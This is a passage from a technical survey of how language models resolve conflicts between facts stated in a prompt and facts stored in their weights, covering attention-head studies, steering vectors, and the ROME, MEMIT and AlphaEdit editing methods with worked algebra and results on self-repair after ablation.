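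They did not test the lookup, which would probably be weakest on questions about a fact's consequences. "What is the tallest structure in Rome?" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so a search that matches on the subject would miss the stored fact that the tower is in Rome, and the model would answer as if it were still in Paris. A looser search would find the right fact more often but would also retrieve irrelevant ones. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models were less likely to follow the false statement when true sentences about other capitals came between it and the question. Filling the prompt with every stored fact that might be relevant could therefore weaken the effect of the one that is.

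### Two answers inside one model

None of these procedures changes the weights, so the model can still recall "Paris". The false statement may even help it do so, because "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" contains the words "Eiffel Tower", and early MLP layers add the usual associations at those words, as they do in a question.

Jin and colleagues saw signs of this when they cut attention links in GPT-2 XL on prompts that stated a false capital. The last token first received information about the question, then drew on the subject and the false capital in the middle and late layers. When the model was answering from memory, cutting the last token's link to the false capital made the memorised answer more probable, while cutting its link to the subject made that answer less probable, so the false statement supported both cities.

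Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. They used direct logit attribution to measure how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b raised the logit of the memorised capital relative to that of the capital in the prompt. Some heads consistently promoted the memorised answer (memory heads) and others the answer in the prompt (in-context heads). The researchers then multiplied the output of one memory head, the seventh in layer 15, by −0.7. Across 62,992 prompts, in-context answers rose from 26 to 86 per cent and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent.

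A factor of zero would have removed the head's contribution, whereas a negative factor makes the head work against the memorised answer. The experiment therefore shows that the head can control the outcome, which is different from showing that it normally does. Amplifying the same head was much less effective, raising memorised answers only to 50 per cent. With the same settings on CounterFact, memorised and in-context answers both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. When Yu and colleagues converted the head's weights into vocabulary tokens, they found mostly geographical words, which suggests that the head deals with places rather than switching between memory and context in general.

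Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads. To score a head, they ran the prompt normally, then ran it again with that head's output taken from a version in which a placeholder replaced the false object, while all other heads kept their normal outputs. For the tower, the score would be

score = [P("Rome") − P("Paris")] normally − [P("Rome") − P("Paris")] with the head's output replaced.

A high score means the head makes the answer "Rome" more likely. Zeroing the heads that worked against the context raised the average use of the false capital from 50 to 89 per cent across eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. Zeroing the heads that worked against memory raised the use of memory from 50 to 94 per cent.

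Removing these heads also worked for other relations. Removing heads chosen on capitals raised LLaMA2-7B's use of false statements about continents from 69 to 99 per cent, though GPT-2 XL's rose only from 59 to 67. The relations tested were all geographical (capitals, official languages, countries and continents), so the result fits both Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the heads are universal and Yu and colleagues' narrower reading. An average gain of 6.2 per cent in recall on general questions with retrieved passages is better evidence that the heads matter more widely. Jin and colleagues did not measure what else the models lost when the heads were removed.

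### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, cast doubt on the idea that each head has a fixed role. They built a set of conflicts called ParaConflict, covering capitals, athletes' sports, book authors and several other relations. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, they found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effect of intervening on several heads together also wasn't always the sum of the separate effects. A head that favours "Paris" after one version of the prompt may therefore favour "Rome" after another, so labels obtained with one prompt template are unreliable for others.

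*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) describes a study in which Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a task that required choosing between the context and prior knowledge. They found a single direction in one layer that controls how sensitive the model is to context. If many attention heads respond to such a direction, that could explain why individual heads switch between favoring the context and favoring prior knowledge while the overall choice stays controllable. This explanation is a conjecture, and the fine-tuning may have made the direction more distinct than it is in an ordinary model.

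Farahani and colleagues obtained a similar control without fine-tuning. They took facts from 27 relations and wrote two contexts for each, both containing the same false object. One made a false claim about the subject, and the other mentioned the object in passing. For the tower, these could be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, according to records" and "Rome has mild winters". Averaging the internal vectors over each kind of context and subtracting gives a steering vector v, which they added to the residual stream h at a chosen layer and position:

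h′ = h + αv, where v = mean(passing mention) − mean(false claim).

A positive α moves the model towards recall and a negative one towards copying. They tried this on Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B.

Copying was easier to induce than recall was to restore. Inducing copying took an α of about −3 and did little harm to fluency, while restoring recall took about +30 and made the output much less fluent. Copying could be induced at the subject, the object or the last token, but recall could be restored only at the false object, where the added vector disrupted attention to "Rome" in later layers. Attention to the subject then rose, and the memorised answer overtook the copied one. At the last token, the intervention came too late to restore recall.

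This is probably because "Rome" is already in the input, so the model only has to attend to it. To restore "Paris", an intervention must first disrupt a strong copying signal, and the weaker recall signal may still not be enough.

"Easier" here doesn't mean "more often successful". On PopQA's questions about entities, the best layer for restoring recall in Gemma2-2B recovered the true answer 66 per cent of the time, while the best layer for inducing copying produced the false one 34 per cent of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the copying test used vague contexts that did little to prompt copying. The standing instruction to copy any answer found in the context may also have strengthened the signal that recall had to overcome. Jin and colleagues, who removed heads instead of adding a vector, got slightly larger gains for memory than for context. The asymmetry agrees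 with Yu and colleagues' result, but it may depend on the type of intervention.

Some neurons also slightly suppress copying from the context. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, which change how spread out the output probabilities are but hardly change the order of the tokens. They held 12 of these neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 at their average activation. Of the answers that had matched neither memory nor context, 2.5 per cent switched to the context, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. The effect is real in Phi-1.5, but it is too small to be a practical way to change what the model says about a given fact.

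### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues varied one feature of the prompt or model at a time, using 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets for five other relations. Larger models gave memorised answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for several other relations. This is partly because small models have memorised fewer facts. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the book authors in the set even when the prompt didn't contradict the correct answer, so a false prompt had no memorised answer to override.

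Yu and colleagues had found that a prompt is less likely to change a model's answer about a frequently mentioned country. The same pattern appeared in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Perhaps a model with enough training data stores even rare facts securely. Further training after pretraining also had no consistent effect. It raised the rate at which the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised capital by 41 percentage points, but lowered it by 10 points for the Qwen3 models.

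Wording had the largest effect. With the same false statement in front, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in the standard question, but gave it 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Unrelated text also changed the answers, though not always in the same direction. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8b, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. These tests used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the exact figures may not hold in ordinary chat. The results are still good reason to distrust any claim, based on a single template, that a model "prefers" context or memory.

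Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up three regimes. When the model sees only a conflicting document, the document's quality determines the answer. When the document competes with the model's own answer, the result depends on how strongly the model was trained on the fact. When the task says which source to use, the instruction determines the answer. The framework was tested on 450 PopQA questions, or 100 for the effect of instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

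| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |

In the middle column, Claude followed the false sentence 95 per cent of the time for the least-known subjects and 72 per cent for the best-known. The location of the Eiffel Tower is very well known, so it would be among the harder facts to change once the model has already said "Paris".

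The instruction result is strong because only the instruction changed. The support for the other two regimes is weaker. These tests didn't vary document quality, so the evidence that it matters comes from comparing two older studies, one with clumsy substitutions and one with fluent passages. When the model had already answered, the next message opened with a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain some of the resistance. The models also knew the right answer to only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions beforehand, so many of the "conflicts" involved no correct memory.

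A prompt can displace a fact without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that when a passage was present, models disregarded answers they could give without any context in more than 60 per cent of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. An irrelevant passage might be one on medieval poetry, placed before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. The finding covers six models and three areas of knowledge, but none of the five models in the table was tested this way. A check of a prompted change could therefore include a control in which an irrelevant passage of the same length precedes the question. If "Paris" disappears then too, its disappearance after the false statement is little evidence that the model accepted the new location.

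### How prompting fails

The new fact can affect answers to unrelated questions. Retain examples prevent much of this for other subjects, such as the Louvre. The new object can also leak into other questions about the same subject, for example by making "Rome" a plausible answer to who designed the tower. Prompting caused less of this leakage than ROME. Zheng and colleagues divided the new object's probability under the edited relation by its average probability under other relations. The ratio fell below 1.1, meaning that the model barely distinguished the edited relation from the others, for 24 per cent of ROME edits, 1 per cent of bare statements and 1.7 per cent of IKE prompts.

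The model can also ignore a fact given in the prompt. The "Of course" result is the clearest warning, because a tester who used only the standard question would have concluded that Qwen3-14B always accepts the prompt. Instructions can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, its use of memory fell from 59 to 13 per cent. A test of a prompted change should therefore include several question forms, including some that lead naturally into the old answer.

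Finally, the model may treat the fact as merely a claim in the prompt. It might answer, "According to the information provided, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The instruction experiment suggests that strong chat models can distinguish what the prompt says from what they already know. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6 per cent of the time, even though the sentence was still in the prompt. This ability can help protect users from false documents, but it also means that one instruction can bring back the old answer after someone has tried to change a belief. The tests of belief depth measure how well prompted beliefs hold up under challenge, including in models trained to accept them.

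## Rewriting a fact directly in the weights

ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that what the layer adds at the token "Tower" makes the rest of the model produce "Rome". The editor picks a layer, then finds one vector that represents the tower and another that makes the model answer "Rome". A short linear algebra calculation then gives the change to the matrix.

### Choosing a layer with causal tracing

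Meng and colleagues picked the layer to edit with causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model: a clean run, a run with noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", and a run with the same noise in which one vector is reset to its value from the clean run. The noise has three times the spread of ordinary token embeddings.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's average probability to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, chosen for each fact as the one that helped most, raised the average to 19.5 per cent, which recovered more than half of the loss.

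Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, but restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers together had a larger effect, which implicated the MLP layers in writing the fact into that vector. To test this further, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs there in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. Meng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early vectors identify the subject and the middle MLP layers look up what the model knows about it.

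Individual facts can differ from this average. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". The traces looked similar overall in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but early attention at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. For GPT-2 XL, they chose layer 18, which is at the centre of the MLP effect.

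### Keys and values

ROME changes only W_out, the second matrix of the MLP layer, written W from here on. Its input, σ(W_in · x), records how active each neuron in the layer is and serves as a key. Multiplying the key by W gives a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. So W works like a lookup table that returns a particular value for each key, though only approximately when it has to hold more keys than it has dimensions. (Attention also has "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

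Any matrix maps some vectors to others, so this interpretation is not limited to MLP layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes applying the same procedure to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

To find the tower's key, k, the editor runs short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, records the neuron activity at "Tower" in the chosen layer, and takes the average. The texts begin with random words because the activity varies with what comes before the name. Meng and colleagues used 20 beginnings, half five tokens long and half ten. Leaving out the random beginnings lowered the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

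Because "is located in" comes after "Tower", k represents the tower and not its location. The layer uses nearly the same key for any information it contributes about the tower's designer, height or material. The new value, v, must therefore set the location to Rome while preserving that other information.

The editor finds v by gradient descent, with all the weights held fixed. A trial vector z takes the place of the layer's output at "Tower", and the optimiser adjusts z to reduce

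loss(z) = average of −log P("Rome" | random beginning + prompt) + KL.

The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the model's probabilities for what follows "Eiffel Tower is a" before and after the substitution, so it penalizes a z that changes what kind of thing the model treats the tower as. After at most 20 steps, the best z becomes v.

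The second term doesn't always work. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that the company had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". GPT-J, given the same edit, still described it as a game.

### Inserting the new pair

W must now return v when it receives k, while its answers to all other keys change as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V a matrix whose columns are their values. The new matrix W′ is the one that

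minimises ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k = v.

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. (The superscript T means that rows and columns change places.) Adding the constraint changes that equation to W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting one from the other gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and the condition W′k = v then fixes Λ. The result is

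W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Each part has a plain meaning:

- v − Wk is the gap between what the layer should return for the tower and what it returns now.
- C records which directions the existing keys use and how strongly. Up to a constant that cancels, it is their covariance without the mean subtracted.
- C⁻¹k is the tower's key after a correction that plays down directions many other keys share.
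- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number that scales the update so that W′k comes out as exactly v.

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors. They collected these by running Wikipedia articles through the model and recording the key at every token, whether or not the token named a subject. The editor computes C once for each layer and reuses it for every later edit. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL then takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

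For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) · s(q), where

s(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

So s(q) is the fraction of the tower's change that q receives. It should be close to 1 for "Eiffel Tower" in a new sentence and close to 0 for "Louvre". A description such as "the iron landmark by the Seine" has its own key, and the formula doesn't guarantee that its fraction will be large.

### The update in two dimensions

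Suppose a layer has only two neurons and writes to a residual stream of two numbers. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The tower's key is k = (1, 0), so its old value is also (1, 0), which stands for Paris in this example. The new value, v = (0, 1), stands for Rome. If the store holds the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1). The inverse of C has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so C⁻¹k = (2/3, −1/3), and its dot product with k is 2/3. Dividing C⁻¹k by 2/3 gives (1, −0.5). Multiplying the gap, as a column, by this row gives the update, a matrix with rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Adding the update to the identity gives W′, with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

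The table compares this with the same edit when the editor ignores the other keys and uses the identity in place of C.

| Key | Output before | Output after, using C | Output after, using the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the tower | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1.5) |

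Both versions change the tower's value completely. With C, the value for (1, 1) shifts by (−0.5, 0.5), half as far as it does without C. But the value for (0, 1), which doesn't change without C, now shifts by (0.5, −0.5). The formula minimises the total squared error, and two half-sized shifts add less squared error than one full-sized shift. It doesn't guarantee that the value for any particular key will stay the same. The value for (0.5, 1) does so only because that key is at right angles to (1, −0.5).

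Both rows of the update are multiples of (1, −0.5), so the update has rank one, which explains the name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one property to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to make 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. After editing, the new object was more probable than the old one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct object was more probable than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. In a separate test of 50 edits, 15 volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a model fine-tuned under a tight limit on weight changes. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

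### Many facts at once

ROME inserts a single fact, and running it thousands of times in succession ruins the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. The edits in a batch must not conflict, so a batch can't put the tower in both Rome and Oslo.

With many facts, the keys become the columns of a matrix K₁ and the gaps v − Wk the columns of a matrix R. The update for one layer is

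Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λ · (average of kkᵀ over sampled keys).

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires W′ to satisfy an equation for the new fact, whereas MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on the new and old facts. The old associations can therefore prevent MEMIT from fully storing the new ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT's update is 0.4 times as large as ROME's, and the edited matrix maps the tower's key to (0.6, 0.4). λ sets how much weight the old associations get, and a typical value is 15,000.

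MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing with the MLP outputs frozen pointed to. For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the vector that the residual stream should hold at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between this target and the current vector. Because this edit changes the input to later layers, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. Layer 5 supplies a quarter of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every step worked perfectly, each layer would contribute the same amount.

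Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J in one batch. The model then answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions and 89.7 per cent of their paraphrases correctly. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent.

### Protecting chosen keys

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed this trade-off by allowing only updates that have no effect on a chosen set of keys. If K₀ holds the keys to preserve, the update Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. The rows of Δ must therefore lie in what they call the null space of K₀, which is the set of vectors at right angles to every preserved key.

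To enforce this, the editor builds a projection matrix P, which removes from any vector the part that lies along the preserved keys. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys lie along it. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero form the columns of a matrix U, and P = UUᵀ. Any update of the form ΔP leaves the outputs for K₀ unchanged, because PK₀ = 0.

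The rest resembles MEMIT. Fang and colleagues minimise the error on the new facts, a penalty on the size of the update, and any disturbance to the keys of earlier edits, which they collect in a matrix K_p. The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The identity matrix I in the bracket comes from the penalty on size.

Suppose the editor of the two-dimensional layer wants to preserve the key (0.5, 1). The directions at right angles to it are the multiples of (1, −0.5), so P has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). Projecting the tower's key gives Pk = (0.8, −0.4), and its product with k is 0.8. Without the size penalty, the update is the gap (−1, 1) times (0.8, −0.4)/0.8, which equals (1, −0.5). This is exactly ROME's update, because a matrix with two columns is fully determined once it has to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) to itself. With the penalty, the divisor is 1.8 and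 the update is only 4/9 as large, but the layer's output for (0.5, 1) still doesn't change.

In a larger layer the two methods differ, because ROME reduces the total drift across a sample of keys, while AlphaEdit aims for no drift on the preserved keys. In the example, preserving both (0, 1) and (1, 1) would leave no direction free for the edit, and P would be zero. In a real layer, K₀ typically comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.01 as free. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that it depends on one fixed sample and on the editor having found the right key for the subject.

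AlphaEdit can't separate the tower's location from its other properties either, because they share a key, and preserving the output for that key would rule out the edit.

Other editing methods don't use this algebra. MEND trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. Each edit takes about a tenth of a second, but training the hypernetwork takes hours or days. GRACE and WISE, like SERAC, add a separate memory.

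### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME and MEMIT both assume that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, and MEMIT edits a few layers around it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing often locates facts in other layers. Many facts appear to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing the default layers still changes them.

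They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Then they used ROME to insert the false object at layer 6 and, in separate edits, at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. They also calculated a rewrite score, which is how much the edit raised the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, the two measures should rise together.

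The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, so edits did slightly worse where the trace was stronger. It was close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Measure of success with ROME | Edit layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
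| New object on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| No change for neighbouring subjects | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first row may be weak evidence, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer but the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The second row is less affected by this problem, and tracing still adds only 2.4 points there. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, zsRE, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and for a different way of locating facts that sets vectors to zero. They held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

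Hase and colleagues also tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with changes other than insertion. They tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and pushing the model back to the answer it gave in the corrupted run. Tracing added almost nothing for erasure, where it seems most likely to matter. It helped most when they kept the noise on the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway, but even then it explained at most 3.2 points more of the variation. That task copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

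Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact. Many layers could store a given fact, and it merely happens to be in some of them. An edit at one layer may then override what several others contribute. This is plausible because ROME's optimiser searches for a vector v that yields "Rome" with the rest of the network running as usual, so v can be large enough to outweigh whatever other layers add in favour of "Paris". The exception, the last layer, also fits the hypothesis. No attention follows that layer's MLP, so a change made there at "Tower" can't reach the end of the sentence. Hase and colleagues point out that the hypothesis still leaves a puzzle, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

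There is still a good case for causal tracing. Meng and colleagues tested ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly as the average trace had indicated. They also tried fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its largest traced effect. The model learned to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but when asked what the tower was, it still described it as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit to the MLP weights, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St Peter's Basilica. The two edits differ in method as well as in the component they change, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the role of the MLP layers than it appears.

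Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token. They think it shows which vectors carry a fact while the model runs, which is a separate question from how to edit the fact. Their result is also fairly consistent with the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If the layers are interchangeable, there is no reason to expect a trace of one fact to identify the best layer for changing it.

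A successful edit can't show where a fact was stored if edits work almost as well at layers where the fact doesn't appear to be. This undermines Meng and colleagues' argument that ROME's success confirms that the edited layers store facts.

Someone about to edit a model would do better to try several layers on a sample of facts and score the results. This needn't take longer than tracing. On one graphics card, Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours to edit all 652 facts at eight layers with one method, and about twelve hours to trace them. Many users neither compare layers nor trace. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, used the default layer in a software library and skipped tracing.

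A default is riskier for a model unlike GPT-J. Hase and colleagues edited only MLP layers, in two models of at most 6 billion parameters. They didn't test models like Qwen, in which early attention seems to hold much of the knowledge. For those models, tracing may still help decide which kind of component to edit.

The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J describe each subject before the edit, then measured how much less probable the edit made those descriptions. Editing later layers generally preserved the descriptions better, while editing earlier layers mostly gave better scores on the edited prompt, its paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. For the tower, editing an early layer may make the model answer "Rome" more reliably, while editing a later one may do less damage to the rest of what it says about the tower.

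## Checking whether the old fact survives a direct edit

When an edited model answers "Rome", the edit may have removed "Paris" from the weights in every form the model could use (erasure), or left it there and only kept it from reaching the output (suppression). The difference matters most when someone edits a model to remove a private address, because the right prompt could bring back a suppressed address.

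ROME is unlikely to erase a fact completely, because it changes only one matrix in one layer. Every other layer and head keeps whatever it contributed to "Paris", and Geva and colleagues found that some of those heads store facts in their own parameters. It is less clear how easily the old answer comes back and whether other parts of the network counteract the edit. They might, because networks often compensate for the loss of a component.

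### What happens after an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls once later layers have reacted to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may depend on the ablated one.

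In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They defined

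self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

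Part of this needs no response from any head or neuron. Before a model converts its final vector into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, even if every other component adds the same amount as before. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that LayerNorm makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

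Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 2.1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.9 instead of 3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but they differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

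### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components oppose an earlier component all the time, and that ablating the earlier one only releases this opposition and doesn't switch anything on.

To test this, they had to vary a component's signal in steps, because a single deletion can't distinguish a switch from a steady response. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) statements to judge true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" differs from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a is the core's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the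 partner, they set it to

m − (λ/2)(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1 the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

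A component with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight. For example, if own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the core is neutral and +4 when the core has the opposite value. An experimenter who saw only the change from −2 to +1 might think that a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

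This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Setting a component to zero, or to its value on another prompt, changes it by a different amount on each prompt, so the apparent repair varies too. But the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, measured at a single token. The result was similar in a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, which used a task about identifying who receives something in a sentence. Seven of ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Much of the self-repair on ordinary text is therefore still unexplained.

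### Why an edit differs from an ablation

An ablation removes a contribution, while an edit also adds a strong one for the wrong answer. In the invented scores used earlier, "Paris" had 8 and "Rome" had 4. Silencing the subject heads lowered "Paris" to 5, and self-repair might raise it back to 7. ROME can leave "Paris" at 8 and raise "Rome" to 9. A component that responds to lost support for "Paris" would not respond in that case, because "Paris" has lost no support.

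A counterweight might still respond to the signal it reads, so if the edit makes that signal point strongly to "Rome", the counterweight should push back towards "Paris". This is unlikely to defeat the edit on the edited prompt. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the response levelled off at large doses, so a strong enough signal may overwhelm it. ROME also searches for its new value while the rest of the network runs as usual, so the search already accounts for any opposition on the prompts it uses. It doesn't account for opposition on other prompts, where the model could return to "Paris".

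This argument extends results from one kind of intervention to another. Ahmad and colleagues changed neurons that encode a verdict, whereas ROME changes an MLP layer's output at the subject.

### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suspected that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same small set of entries in the edited matrix, whatever the fact. If so, deleting those entries should bring back the old answers, even for edits that weren't used to find them.

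A mask K is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps an edited weight where K has a one and deletes it where K has a zero. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits at once, swapping in the matrix for each edit in turn and adjusting only the mask. The training loss was

β · KL + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, R + 3), where R = −[log P(old) − log P(new)].

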